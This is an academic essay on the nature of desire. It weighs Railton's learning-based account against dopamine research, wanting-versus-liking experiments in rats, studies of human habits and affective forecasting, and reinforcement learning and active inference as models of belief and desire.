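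The dispute affects how well this research supports Railton's account. If dopamine reflects errors in expected reward, the brain makes something like the comparison between outcome and expectation that his account requires. If ANCCR is right, the same recordings show an animal learning what causes what, which seems more like belief. Railton's account could still be true, since the brain might make the comparison in some other way, but he could not cite dopamine as evidence for it.

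### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge distinguishes the pleasure of a reward, which he calls "liking", from the pull that the reward or its cue exerts on behaviour, which he calls "wanting" or *incentive salience*. Rats cannot report pleasure, but like human infants they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Experimenters can use these reactions to measure "liking" separately from "wanting".

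Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, examined rats after destroying nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. The rats would starve with food in front of them. But when experimenters put sugar in their mouths, the rats showed the usual signs of pleasure, and they could still learn to find a taste disgusting. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is needed for wanting, but not for pleasure or for learning what is pleasant.

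Steinberg's results make it hard to deny that dopamine has a role in learning. It may have a role in both learning and motivation, as Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) propose in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*. Even so, a rat that enjoys sugar but makes no effort to get it is good evidence that evaluation can survive the loss of motivation.

Wanting can also occur without much pleasure. Carruthers describes some of the evidence in *Liking versus Wanting*, a draft he left unrevised after a reviewer noted how much it overlapped with work by Berridge and Richard Holton. Stimulating one small region of a rat's brain makes it eat more vigorously and work harder for food without increasing its signs of pleasure. Stimulating another increases the signs of pleasure but not the amount it eats. Decades ago, doctors gave a few patients a button that sent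 a current to electrodes deep in their brains. The patients pressed it almost constantly, and observers at first thought they had found a pleasure centre. But the patients showed little enjoyment and mostly reported an urge to press again.

In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson propose that addiction develops when repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system overreact to drugs and their cues. Pleasure depends on smaller and more fragile systems that do not need dopamine, so a person may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it the same amount or less.

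A different theory attributes addiction to faulty learning. David Redish proposed in 2004 that some drugs directly cause a surge of dopamine that no expectation can cancel. In the example of the tone, the error when the juice arrives falls to zero once the monkey expects it. If a drug adds a fixed amount to the error every time, the error never reaches zero and the learned value keeps rising. In Railton's terms, the drug would then corrupt the evaluating part of desire. On Berridge and Robinson's theory, the evaluation may be quite accurate, but the action-guiding part stops following it. Their theory better fits someone who craves a drug while saying that it is no longer worth taking.

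### Rats that wanted a disgusting taste

Redish's theory and the standard temporal-difference account both imply that a cue attracts an animal only because of what has followed it in the past. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational 'Wanting'*, tested this on rats as follows:

1. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and a pump then squirted salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, which is roughly the saltiness of the Dead Sea. A second lever predicted sugar solution in the same way, and a third predicted nothing.
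2. The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.
3. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that make the body behave as if it were short of salt. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so these rats had never been in that state.
4. The next day, the levers appeared again, but no solution followed.

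The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, although they had only ever found that solution disgusting. They were no keener than before on the sugar lever and still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers. When the experimenters later squirted salt into their mouths again, the rats showed many signs of pleasure, but these pleasant experiences did not make the lever any more attractive. After several days with access to salt, the rats lost much of their interest in the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the test.

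*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* sets out the computational model behind the experiment, which combines the animal's learned value for a cue with its present bodily state. In the version for salt, the logarithm of a factor κ (kappa) is added to the learned value. When the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the value stays the same. If the learned value is −2 and a shortage of salt raises κ to 20, the logarithm is about 3 and the lever's pull becomes about +1. The rats' indifference to the third lever and unchanged response to the sugar lever show that κ cannot apply to every cue alike. The rats must have remembered which lever went with a *salty* taste.

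The experiment refutes the claim that wanting can change only through experience of the outcome. A change in the rats' bodies changed what they wanted, and they first approached the lever before anything had turned out better than they expected. They had not been wrong to avoid it earlier, since such strong salt is bad for a rat that does not need it.

A theory on which all learning is in belief explains this result no better. The rats had never tasted salt in this state, so they had no evidence that it would taste pleasant. This counts against a defender who might say that they had always wanted pleasant tastes and now believed that salt would provide one. In the standard model's own terms, the simplest description is that the rats kept their belief about the lever and acquired a new desire for salt, so a desire changed without any learned change in belief. This result does not quite decide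 between Railton and the standard model, though, because the desire did not change in response to experience.

Railton can accept the result if he allows that favour can change for reasons other than disappointment and pleasant surprise. His definition requires only that favour *tends* to rise or fall with how things turn out. In over 80 per cent of the rats, the lever also evoked expressions of pleasure before any salt arrived, so their evaluation of salt seems to have changed together with their motivation. We would expect this if the two belong to a single state, but a separate evaluation and motivation might also both respond to the same bodily change.

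Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with experiments in which rats had to act to get salt. Rats newly short of salt often failed to work for it until they had tasted it in that state, just as hungry rats in the incentive learning experiments had to eat a food while hungry. Robinson and Berridge suggest that an animal deciding what to do relies on its memory of how good an outcome was, whereas a cue can become attractive at once. In one older experiment, rats short of salt did press more on a lever that had delivered it, but the lever was also a cue for salt, so the division is plausible but not entirely sharp. If the division holds, Railton's account fits desires that guide deliberate action better than it fits the attraction of a cue.

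### Schroeder: desires as the source of reward

In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) list dogmas that philosophers ought to re-examine, including the idea that the brain's reward system is the key to understanding desire. Timothy Schroeder defends a version of this idea in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). He argues that pleasure and motivation are only typical effects of desire, and that a state is an intrinsic desire because of its role in a basic kind of learning. Roughly, someone intrinsically desires an outcome if her brain treats it as a reward, so that representing it as real contributes to the signal that drives this learning. For example, if a father wants his daughter to be happy, seeing her happy strengthens whatever tendencies in him led up to it.

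This theory allows for desires that can never lead to action. Someone who wants a comet to miss a distant planet can do nothing about it, but news that it missed could still act as a reward. One possible objection is that dopamine cells stop responding to juice once a monkey expects it, though the monkey presumably still wants it. Schroeder can reply that the desire corresponds to the reward term in the equation, not to the error. In the worked example, the error falls to zero because the monkey's expectation has risen to 1, but the juice still contributes a reward of 1.

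Schroeder and Railton therefore use the same science in nearly opposite ways. For Railton, the part of a desire that changes through learning resembles the *value* in the equation, which is corrected by errors. For Schroeder, an intrinsic desire helps determine the *reward* used to correct that value. On Schroeder's theory, if the young lawyer intrinsically wants partnership, becoming a partner will reinforce what she did to get there. Her dissatisfaction then shows that her other desires are frustrated, not that her desire for partnership was mistaken.

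A common objection is that Schroeder has the order of explanation backwards. We would expect the father to learn from his daughter's happiness *because* he wants her to be happy. It also seems possible for a creature to want things passionately and never learn anything from getting them. Schroeder can reply that he is describing what desire turned out to be, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and that imaginary creatures are irrelevant. This reply works only if the reward system produces most of what people ordinarily associate with desire, including motivation and pleasure. The rats that enjoyed sugar without seeking it show that pleasure can occur without motivation, so the system cannot be working as one simple unit.

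### Schroeder's case against cognitivism

In the same collection, just before Railton's chapter, Schroeder uses brain research to argue against cognitivism, the family of views on which beliefs about what is good or what we have reason to do can play the part of desires. Gregory's view is one of these. Schroeder's argument also draws on earlier work with Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols. In outline:

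- The brain prepares many possible movements at once, and a group of structures called the basal ganglia helps to select which of them go ahead.
- Dopamine from the reward system strongly influences this selection.
- In Parkinson's disease, many of the cells that supply this dopamine die. Patients find it increasingly hard to start moving, even when they still believe that they have good reason to move.
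- Beliefs about value seem to depend mainly on other parts of the brain, and they do not appear able to produce action on their own when the dopamine supply fails.
- What moves people therefore seems to be the reward system, where Schroeder locates desires, and not their beliefs about value.

The argument gives cognitivists something to explain, but it faces the same reply as Smith's argument from depression. A patient who cannot get out of a chair may *want* to get up as well as think he should, so the disease may damage a mechanism that any motivating state, whether belief or desire, needs to produce action.

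Experiments on learning also make it doubtful that the reward system is involved only in desire. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, gave rats a reward first and a cue afterwards. The rats learned how the cue was related to that particular reward, unless the experimenters silenced their dopamine cells as the reward gave way to the cue. Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine helps animals learn in general, rather than only attaching value to things. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews other evidence for this conclusion. If dopamine also helps animals learn which events go together, then activity in the reward system is not enough by itself to show that a desire is present rather than a belief. A cognitivist could say that a belief about reasons involves both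 the cortex and the reward system.

### Carruthers: deciding by feeling

Carruthers thinks that people choosing between a beach holiday and a walking holiday imagine each one and respond to the thought with some degree of good or bad feeling. This *valence* gives them a common scale for comparing things as different as sunshine and exercise. He holds that valence represents its object as good or bad to some degree without using the concept GOOD. A rat or an infant could therefore see food as good without having beliefs about goodness, which avoids a difficulty for Gregory's view.

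Carruthers and Railton agree that an evaluation normally guides what people pursue and can be accurate or inaccurate. Schroeder differs from both, because on his theory a desire can exist without any such feeling. Evidence that the brain uses overlapping networks for many kinds of pleasure and displeasure supports the idea of a common currency, but it does not show that the currency *represents* goodness. The same activity could make the beach more attractive without having any content that could be true or false.

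Addiction is an exception to the rule that people decide by feeling. A person with an addiction may foresee no pleasure in a drug and still make elaborate plans to get it. Carruthers concludes that the reward system can give people a new goal directly, without making it seem good to them. He argues that the behavior isn't a habit, because habits consist of familiar movements, and someone who usually injects a drug will snort it if that is the only way to take it. An addicted person will also be distressed if he can't get the drug at all, whereas people are rarely upset when they have to interrupt a habit. The craving isn't much like the urge to run from a bear either, since that urge calls for one kind of movement and no planning. Carruthers compares addiction to the way he starts another game of solitaire after he has stopped enjoying it and decided to go back to work.

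If he is right, addiction is an even harder case for Railton's definition of desire. Railton could call the goal an intention that a desire would normally produce, but he would then have to accept that people can form intentions and act on them intelligently without the evaluation he regards as part of desire.

### What the error signal leaves open

Even if temporal-difference learning is the right account of dopamine, a defender of the standard model can call the *value* in the equation a belief, since it is an expectation of future reward. The *reward* can stand for a desire that never changes. On this reading, a monkey that learns to respond to the tone has always wanted juice and has discovered that the tone predicts it. The recordings fit both this reading and Railton's, because both imply the same prediction errors at the same times.

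An animal's bodily state complicates the idea of a fixed reward. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine cells in rats normally fire less when the rats taste salt, but fire more at the same taste after the rats have been deprived of salt. Whether the taste counts as good or bad therefore depends on whether the rat lacks salt. A defender of the standard model can say that the rat's desire stays constant and is for a healthy balance of salt, or for pleasure. But the equation represents reward only as a number, so we cannot use it to tell whether the rat wants salt, a pleasant taste or relief.

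Burke and colleagues trained mice to associate a tone with sugar in widely spaced trials, and gave some of them chocolate milk between trials. If all rewards had counted alike, these mice should have needed about 27 pairings to learn that the tone predicted sugar, but they needed only 12. They had evidently learned about sugar in particular, not just reward in general. This shows that the mice distinguished the two drinks, but it doesn't show that they wanted sugar for itself.

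A dopamine response to a cue also does not show that an animal will act on the cue. In another experiment by Burke and colleagues, two mice never learned to lick for sugar when the tone sounded, although their dopamine responses to the tone developed much as they did in the other mice.

The equation also has no term for whether a reward is worth having. An error of zero means only that the reward matched the learner's expectation. A rat that correctly expects a drug to produce a large surge of dopamine makes no error by this measure, even if the drug is killing it. The dopamine signal therefore does not give Railton the independent standard of value he needs.

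## Human habits, skills and mistaken wants

Unlike rats, people can say beforehand what they expect from an outcome and afterwards how they feel about it, so researchers can check whether disappointment leads people to expect less next time. People also do many things that do not seem to come from a desire for any outcome, such as kicking a door in anger or taking a familiar turning by mistake. If belief and desire do not explain these actions, both the standard model and Railton's revision cover less of human behaviour than they appear to.

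### Acts of anger and fear

In "Arational Actions" (1991), Rosalind Hursthouse argued that people do some things intentionally but for no reason. One of her examples is Jane, who hates Joan so much that she tears at Joan's photograph and gouges out the eyes. Jane does not think this will hurt Joan, and she is not doing it to calm herself down. Hursthouse held that Jane's hatred explains the action and that no pair of belief and desire does.

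A follower of Davidson can find a belief and a desire even here. Jane wants to gouge the eyes in a photograph of Joan, and she believes that the photograph in front of her is of Joan. Bloom (2010), in *Explaining Emotional Outbursts*, gives a Davidsonian account of such cases. Davidson did not require Jane to see anything good in the action, and her belief makes a difference, since she would presumably stop if she noticed the photograph was of someone else.

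*Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (2015) rejects the Humean reply to Hursthouse, arguing that belief-desire pairs are neither necessary nor sufficient for causing emotional actions. The pair does not explain Jane's fury or where her desire came from, since someone who calmly defaced the photograph for a bet could have the same belief and also want to gouge out the eyes. A Humean can fairly say that the model was never meant to explain the origin of desires. Jane is a harder case for Railton, since she may not expect any satisfaction or benefit from what she does.

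Tamar Gendler's "Alief and Belief" (2008) begins with a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors step onto it because they believe it is safe, but many tremble and feel an urge to get off. Gendler attributes this to an *alief*, an automatic state that links a representation (a long drop), a feeling (fear) and a readiness to act (backing away). Aliefs respond to appearances and habit more than to evidence, so a person can have one that conflicts with what she believes. Law described someone with a fear of heights as believing that he will fall, which would contradict any belief that he is safe. Gendler's account avoids this contradiction by attributing the fear to an alief.

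Trembling is not an intentional action, so the standard model does not have to explain it. A visitor who deliberately turns back may want to stop feeling afraid and believe that leaving will help. Eric Mandelbaum (2013) also doubted that aliefs are a distinct kind of state. If an alief represents that there is a dangerous drop, it looks like a belief, and if it is only a chain of associations, it is hard to see how it could explain such varied behaviour.

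If aliefs exist, they are human states that represent the world and prompt action, rather like the hen's food call in Millikan's account. They give Railton little support, though, because a visitor who crosses the walkway safely has learned that it holds but may be just as frightened the next time.

### Habits and fast skills

Carruthers thinks that the exceptions to the model go far beyond emotional outbursts. Carruthers, in *Which actions?*, a summary of part of his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, lists several kinds of action that people do not perform for reasons:

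- fast responses, as in many sports, which a player can start and largely complete before consciously seeing what he is responding to
- the detailed movements that make up everyday actions and skills
- habits
- actions that emotions cause directly, such as making a disgusted face or turning to run from a sudden threat

In *Habits, Skills, and Know-How* (2025), a chapter of the book, he counts many acts of speech among the fast, skilled actions. He thinks people overlook how common all these actions are because they reinterpret them afterwards. A tennis player might say he saw heavy topspin on the serve and decided to hit his return down the line. But if he started to move before he was conscious of the ball's path, he made no such conscious decision.

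However, the standard model does not require beliefs and desires to be conscious. The player wants to win the point and knows how to deal with different serves, and both states might guide a stroke he has no time to think about. If his coach told him to lob every return and his fast responses changed to match, that would be evidence that they depend on what he is trying to do. Carruthers could accept that the player chose to lob for a reason but deny that he chose the details of each stroke. Davidson's model does not imply that he chose them, because the player's action is intentional under the description "returning the serve" but need not be intentional under a description of how he turned his wrist.

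Carruthers rejects some philosophers' view that people are passive in their habits and skills, which would be another way to exclude these actions from the model. He agrees that actions people have thought about draw on more of their beliefs and values, but he holds that a spontaneous action is just as much something the person does.

Habits are a more serious problem because they can conflict with what a person wants. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a professor who tries to enter his building by the door he has used for years, although he knows that builders have recently closed it. They explain that, on most modern accounts, a familiar context triggers a habitual response directly. But the professor wanted to get into the building, so he may have acted on that desire and briefly forgotten that the door was closed. The example would be better evidence for a habit if he walked up to the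 door on a day when he had no wish to go in.

### Looking for habits in the laboratory

Experimenters can create a case of that kind with outcome devaluation, the method they use on rats. If long practice creates habits in people too, those with more training should be more likely to keep responding for an outcome that has become worthless. A 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show this. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to produce the effect, the last two of them close copies of Tricomi's experiment:

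| People | Task | Amounts of training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected the electrodes on that wrist |
| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed the earpiece |
| 43 | Press a key to win coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost points |
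| 64 | Press a key for sweets or corn chips | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| 51 | Press a key for sweets or popcorn | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

In the tests that followed, people gave fewer responses for the worthless outcome. In the shock experiment, they cut their responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist by 74 per cent on average, and to the other signal by only 2 per cent. Longer training did not reliably weaken this effect in any of the experiments. The noise experiment showed a hint of a difference, but the people with the most training adjusted as well as those with the least. In the last three experiments, the data favoured, by about four to one, a model in which training made no difference.

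De Wit and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these failures. People sometimes responded for the worthless outcome, especially in the snack experiments, so they may have had habits that did not depend on the length of training. The training may also have been too short. De Wit's team cites a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. But four laboratories later jointly tested the effect of training length and also found no statistical evidence for it.

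Hardwick and colleagues (2019) argued that people do form such habits but usually stop them in time. They taught 22 people to press a different key for each of four unfamiliar symbols, with 4,000 practice trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two symbols. With no time limit, people learned the new arrangement in 44 trials on average, about as quickly as with another set of symbols they had hardly practised.

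The habit appeared only when people had to hurry. They heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The experimenters varied how long before that tone the symbol appeared. With less than about 300 milliseconds to prepare, people were guessing. Between 300 and 600 milliseconds, they often pressed the key that had been correct before the swap. With more time, they usually pressed the new one. They showed no such preference for the old key with the symbols they had barely practised. Another 14 people, who practised 20,000 times over 20 days, were even more likely to press the old key when rushed.

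In the model that Hardwick and colleagues fitted to these results, a symbol first makes the person prepare the old response, and a slower, goal-directed process then replaces it with the correct one. The person presses the old key only if she has to respond after preparing the old response but before replacing it. This would explain why de Wit's participants seemed to have no habits, since they had time to hold back a habitual response. In *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits* (2022), Van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues report that people also rely more on habit when they have to keep other things in mind.

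Hardwick's experiment does not quite show that people act without a relevant belief and desire. Participants still wanted to press the correct key after the experimenters changed which key was correct. They might have pressed the old key because an old belief came to mind faster than the new one. *Kicking the habit* (2018) raises a similar doubt about earlier experiments by de Wit's group, in which people's knowledge of the outcomes could have controlled their seemingly habitual behaviour.

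A field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe is harder to explain this way. People who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat more of it there even when it was stale, but not in a meeting room. They presumably liked stale popcorn no better in a cinema. A defender could still say they wanted something to chew during the film. But unless the defender says in advance which desires people bring to the cinema, this kind of explanation could fit any habit.

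The standard model therefore probably does not explain everything people do. But the laboratory evidence suggests that habits override what people want mainly when they are rushed or distracted, so the model can still explain the many actions that people have time to choose.

### Intention as a third state

Even a deliberate choice may involve more than a belief and a desire. In *Beyond Belief and Desire*, Smith adds a third element, the exercise of the person's capacity to be instrumentally rational. This might help explain the case of Davidson's climber, whose nerves loosen his grip without his exercising that capacity.

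Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that the missing state is intention. Suppose a woman can stop at either of two bookshops on her way home, and her beliefs and desires don't favour either one. She can still decide on one. Once she has, she starts to think about where to park, and she doesn't reconsider unless something new comes up. Intentions also have to be consistent in a way that desires do not. If she has time for only one shop, she can reasonably want to visit both, but she cannot reasonably intend to.

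A defender of the standard model might define an intention as a person's strongest desire plus her belief that she will act on it. In the bookshop case, her decision might also give her an extra desire to stick to her plan. But a smoker can want a cigarette more than anything else, and expect to give in, without having decided to smoke. The definition seems to miss the difference between predicting what one will do and deciding to do it. Davidson at first hoped to do without a separate state of intending. In "Intending" (1978), he accepted that someone can intend to do something without having begun to do it, and identified the intention with an unconditional judgement in favour of the action. Sinhababu has since defended an account that uses only desire and belief.

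Carruthers thinks that intentions also play some of the roles that philosophers assign to belief. His *Belief and Knowledge* gives the example of a juror who weighs the evidence and makes up her mind that the defendant is guilty. In many such cases, he argues, the result is a commitment to think and act as if the defendant were guilty, which is an intention and not a belief. If he is right, an explanation that cites her "belief" in the defendant's guilt may be citing an intention, which has the opposite direction of fit.

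Belief and desire can still be important if Bratman is right, because people usually form intentions in light of both. But changes in desire would be harder to detect. A lawyer who now wants partnership less than she did may stay for years because she has committed herself to it, so her staying would not show that disappointment had left her desire unchanged.

### How people expect to feel

If behaviour is an unreliable sign of such a change, researchers can instead ask people what they expect to feel and compare this with what they later report. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call these predictions *affective forecasts*. They found that people tend to overestimate how much and for how long an event will affect them, an error known as the *impact bias*. For example, university teachers expected to be unhappy for years if they were denied a permanent post, but those who were turned down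 recovered better than they had predicted.

Wilson, Gilbert and their colleagues explained the impact bias in two ways. People focus on the event and forget how much else will be going on in their lives, and they underestimate how well they will cope with bad news. Both errors affect the kind of expectation that Railton includes in desire, and either can lead someone to want the wrong thing.

Researchers dispute the size of the bias. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, proposed that it comes partly from how researchers ask their questions. A football fan who is asked how happy he will be in general after a defeat may instead say how he will feel about the defeat. If researchers later ask only how happy he is in general, his two answers will differ even if he predicted his feelings about the defeat perfectly.

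A wrong forecast also need not lead to a bad choice. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, distinguish *absolute* accuracy, how close predicted feelings are to actual ones, from *relative* accuracy, how well the two correlate. Someone who expects 9 from partnership and 7 from teaching, but would get 6 and 4, overestimates both and still prefers the better job.

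### Misremembered predictions

Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010), in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, suggest that people often fail to improve at such forecasts, despite a lifetime of practice, because they forget what they predicted. If someone expects to be miserable, feels fine, and then remembers having expected to feel fine, she will not notice that she was wrong.

The first two studies by Meyvis and colleagues tested how well people remembered their predictions. Before the 2005 Super Bowl, 19 fans of the losing team predicted how happy they would be in general five days after a defeat. On a scale from 1 to 7, they predicted 3.95 on average and later reported 4.89, but remembered having predicted 4.47. In 2008, 73 supporters of John McCain predicted how happy they would be about the result a week after a victory for Barack Obama. On a scale from 1 to 9, they predicted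 1.89, reported 2.73 and remembered predicting 2.44. The election study partly answers Levine's objection, because the researchers asked about feelings towards the result both times. The supporters' predictions were still too low, though by less than one point.

To test whether current feelings affect these memories, the researchers played music to 52 students while asking how happy they had expected to be if Obama became the Democratic candidate. The happiness they remembered expecting averaged 6.75 out of 9 among students who heard cheerful Mozart and 5.54 among those who heard sombre Mahler. The difference was only just statistically significant.

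The next study tested whether such lapses of memory hinder learning. Forty students named an important purchase they were considering and predicted how happy they would be with and without it. They expected a large difference. About two months later, the students who had made their purchase were no happier than those who had not. The students' average estimate of how much purchases affect their happiness then fell, but only from 5.50 to 5.05 out of 7. It fell by 0.71 among the half who remembered their predictions more accurately and by a statistically insignificant 0.27 among the other half. The overall link between accurate memory and learning narrowly missed statistical significance.

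In a more direct test, 53 students predicted how much they would enjoy a jelly bean after eating one they liked more and after eating one they liked less. They marked their ratings on a line and expected the earlier bean to make a difference of about 35 millimetres, but when they ate the beans, the difference was about 9 millimetres. The experimenters then showed some of the students their original predictions and asked everyone to make similar predictions about ice cream. Those who had seen their predictions expected a difference 31.8 millimetres smaller than before, while the others expected one 11.9 millimetres smaller.

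This supports the idea that a reminder helps people learn, but the comparison exaggerates how much. Judging by the averages, the reminded students started with larger predictions than the others, about 41 millimetres compared with about 30, so they had more room to improve. They still ended with smaller predictions, about 9 millimetres compared with about 18.

People can fail to learn from a wrong prediction because they forget it or because they misremember the experience itself. Holidaymakers who had overestimated how much they would enjoy a cycling trip later recalled enjoying it as much as they had expected. Forecasts can also improve without learning. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who did badly on a personality test later expected similar results to upset them less, but they may only have decided that the test was worthless.

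Recent work suggests that misremembering a prediction need not always prevent people from noticing that it was wrong. Boeltzig, Schubotz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*, questioned 243 American voters before and after the 2024 presidential election. Afterwards, Kamala Harris's voters remembered predicting a less fair election than they really had, and Donald Trump's voters remembered predicting a fairer one. But Harris's voters also overestimated how optimistic they had been, which would make their disappointment seem larger. The study asked about fairness and optimism rather than future happiness, so it does not replicate the work of Meyvis and colleagues.

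Ricardo points out in *Learning from Experience* that there is much less research on whether people correct their forecasts than on why they get them wrong. The evidence that poor memory prevents correction comes mainly from the studies of purchases and jelly beans, both of which were small.

### How weak the tendency to learn may be

Railton claims only that desires *tend* to adjust in response to outcomes, and a tendency can be real but weak. The students who tried the jelly beans did lower their expectations, and a reminder seems to have made the correction larger. We would expect this if people tend to learn from outcomes but poor memory limits how much they learn.

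These studies measured people's predictions, not their desires, so the students may only have revised a belief about what would make them happy. Railton could answer that favour may change even when explicit predictions do not, as when someone loses interest in shopping but still says that purchases make her happy. To test this, researchers would have to measure desire separately, for instance by how much effort or money people will put into a similar purchase.

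Meyvis and colleagues also point out that misremembering might improve a prediction about exactly the same experience, if people base the new prediction on the one they think they made. Misremembering does harm when they predict how a similar but new experience will feel. The lawyer might learn that she does not want to be a partner and still expect just as much from her next promotion, because she has not corrected the way she forms her desires.

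The weakness of the tendency matters most for desires that people seldom get to test. Under the simple rule for correcting expectations, with a learning rate of 0.1, someone who expects 10 and always gets 4 needs about 17 outcomes to bring her expectation down to 5. People can easily drink enough coffee to correct their expectations of it this way, but few change careers often enough to do the same.

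## Reinforcement learning and active inference as models of belief and desire

The simple rule for correcting expectations also works in machines. In reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its designers can read every number inside it, so they don't have to infer its expectations from its behavior. They still have to decide which of those numbers, if any, to call a desire. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, makes this question harder to avoid, because some of its supporters think it can explain action without desires.

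### The parts of a reinforcement learner

A reinforcement learner can have up to four parts:

- a *world model*, which predicts what each action will lead to
- a *reward function*, which gives each outcome a number
- *value estimates*, which predict how much reward will follow in the long run
- a *policy*, which selects an action in each situation

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) describes Q-learning, one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. The program has no world model. It keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each entry is an estimate of the value of taking that action in that situation, and the program picks the action with the highest entry.

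Suppose such a program starts with the lawyer's expectations, with entries of 10 for partnership and 6 for teaching. Its reward function gives 4 a month for partnership and 6 a month for teaching. For simplicity, each entry estimates only the next month's reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, the entry for partnership falls to 5.5 after two months, which is below the entry for teaching, so the program switches to teaching.

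Like the dopamine recordings, this change can be described in two ways. If the reward function is the program's desire, only a prediction about where to find reward has changed, as the standard model implies. If the value estimates are desires, the program's desire for partnership has weakened, as Railton would say.

The reward function resembles an intrinsic desire because it does not depend on anything the program has learned. But it doesn't move the program by itself. A Q-learner that has a reward function but no useful value estimates has no basis for choosing between actions. In many programs, the reward function isn't part of the learner, which receives a number from its surroundings after each action. Schroeder could accept this, because he thinks motivation is only a typical effect of desire. This is harder for a Humean to accept, because a Humean needs desire to be the state that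 moves the agent.

The value estimates guide action, and they can be accurate or inaccurate. However, Railton defines a desire as an attitude to a representation of an outcome, and a Q-learner doesn't represent outcomes. Its table might have a high entry for pressing a lever, but nothing in the table refers to the pellets the lever delivers. If an experimenter spoiled the pellets away from the lever, the entry would stay the same until the program pressed the lever and got a bad result. The program would therefore fail the devaluation test, like the rats that kept pressing out of habit. By Heyes and Dickinson's criterion, its pressing does not depend on a desire for pellets.

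A learner with a world model can pass the test. It predicts that the lever will deliver pellets, looks up what pellets are now worth, and stops pressing. Here the reward function guides action directly, if the learner has access to it. If the learner has to learn from experience how rewarding pellets are, it needs an *estimate* of their reward, which can be wrong. Balleine's hungry rats seem to have been in this position.

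Railton's account therefore fits a Q-learner's value for an action less well than it fits an estimate of how rewarding an outcome is. But a defender of the standard model can call that estimate a belief about reward, just as he called the lawyer's favour a belief about satisfaction.

An *actor-critic* learner, which stores its policy separately from its value estimates, comes closer to Railton's compound state. The critic predicts reward, and the policy shifts towards actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. If this connection broke, the learner might keep choosing a drug after the critic's estimate of it had fallen sharply. That would resemble a craving for something the person no longer favours, but it wouldn't show that the critic and the policy are two parts of one desire rather than a belief and a separate desire.

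The policy alone is only a disposition to act, so it is a poor model of desire for anyone who shares Quinn's intuition about the man with the radios.

### Movements that begin as predictions

Active inference belongs to a family of theories called predictive processing. On these theories, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses and works to reduce the difference between its predictions and the actual signals. It can do this by revising its predictions, which is how the theories explain perception, or by acting to change the signals.

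Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, explain how a person raises an arm on this account:

1. The brain predicts the signals that the muscles and joints would send if the arm were already up.
2. The arm is still down, so the actual signals don't match.
3. The brain gives its prediction more weight than the signals, so it does not revise the prediction.
4. Reflexes contract the muscles until the signals match the prediction.

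The prediction is false at first, and the movement makes it true. The weight in the third step, called *precision*, represents how reliable the brain takes a prediction or signal to be. The account has no separate command to move or desire for the arm to be up.

Supporters of the theory explain larger actions in the same way. They say a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry later and so expects itself to press. In *Beyond desire?* (2019), the philosopher Andy Clark argues that desires are webs of prior "beliefs", some of which bring about actions. If so, a single kind of state serves as both belief and desire.

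Yon and colleagues object that one prediction cannot serve as both a belief and a desire at once. Giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. To reach for a mug, the brain would have to discount the evidence that the hand is still at the person's side. Yet people track their hand as it moves and adjust their reach if something disturbs it. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same problem for speech, since speakers monitor and correct their movements as they speak.

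A supporter of active inference could answer that the brain makes two predictions, one about where the hand is now and another about where it will be. That would solve the problem, but only by bringing back two states with different roles. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but deny that this could be true of every level.

### The hungry agent and the dark room

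If an agent only tries to avoid prediction errors, it is hard to see why it would ever leave a dark room, where it can predict everything it will see. The usual answer is that the agent has *optimistic priors*, or firm expectations of things that are good for it, such as a full stomach. As it gets hungry, its prediction error increases, and it has to leave the room and eat to remove the error.

Colin Klein asked in "What Do Predictive Coders Want?" (2018) why the agent would not change its prediction instead. A starving creature could reduce its errors by ceasing to expect food. It would soon die, but according to *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024), Klein's point is that a creature whose basic aim is to reduce error always seems to have the option of revising its prediction.

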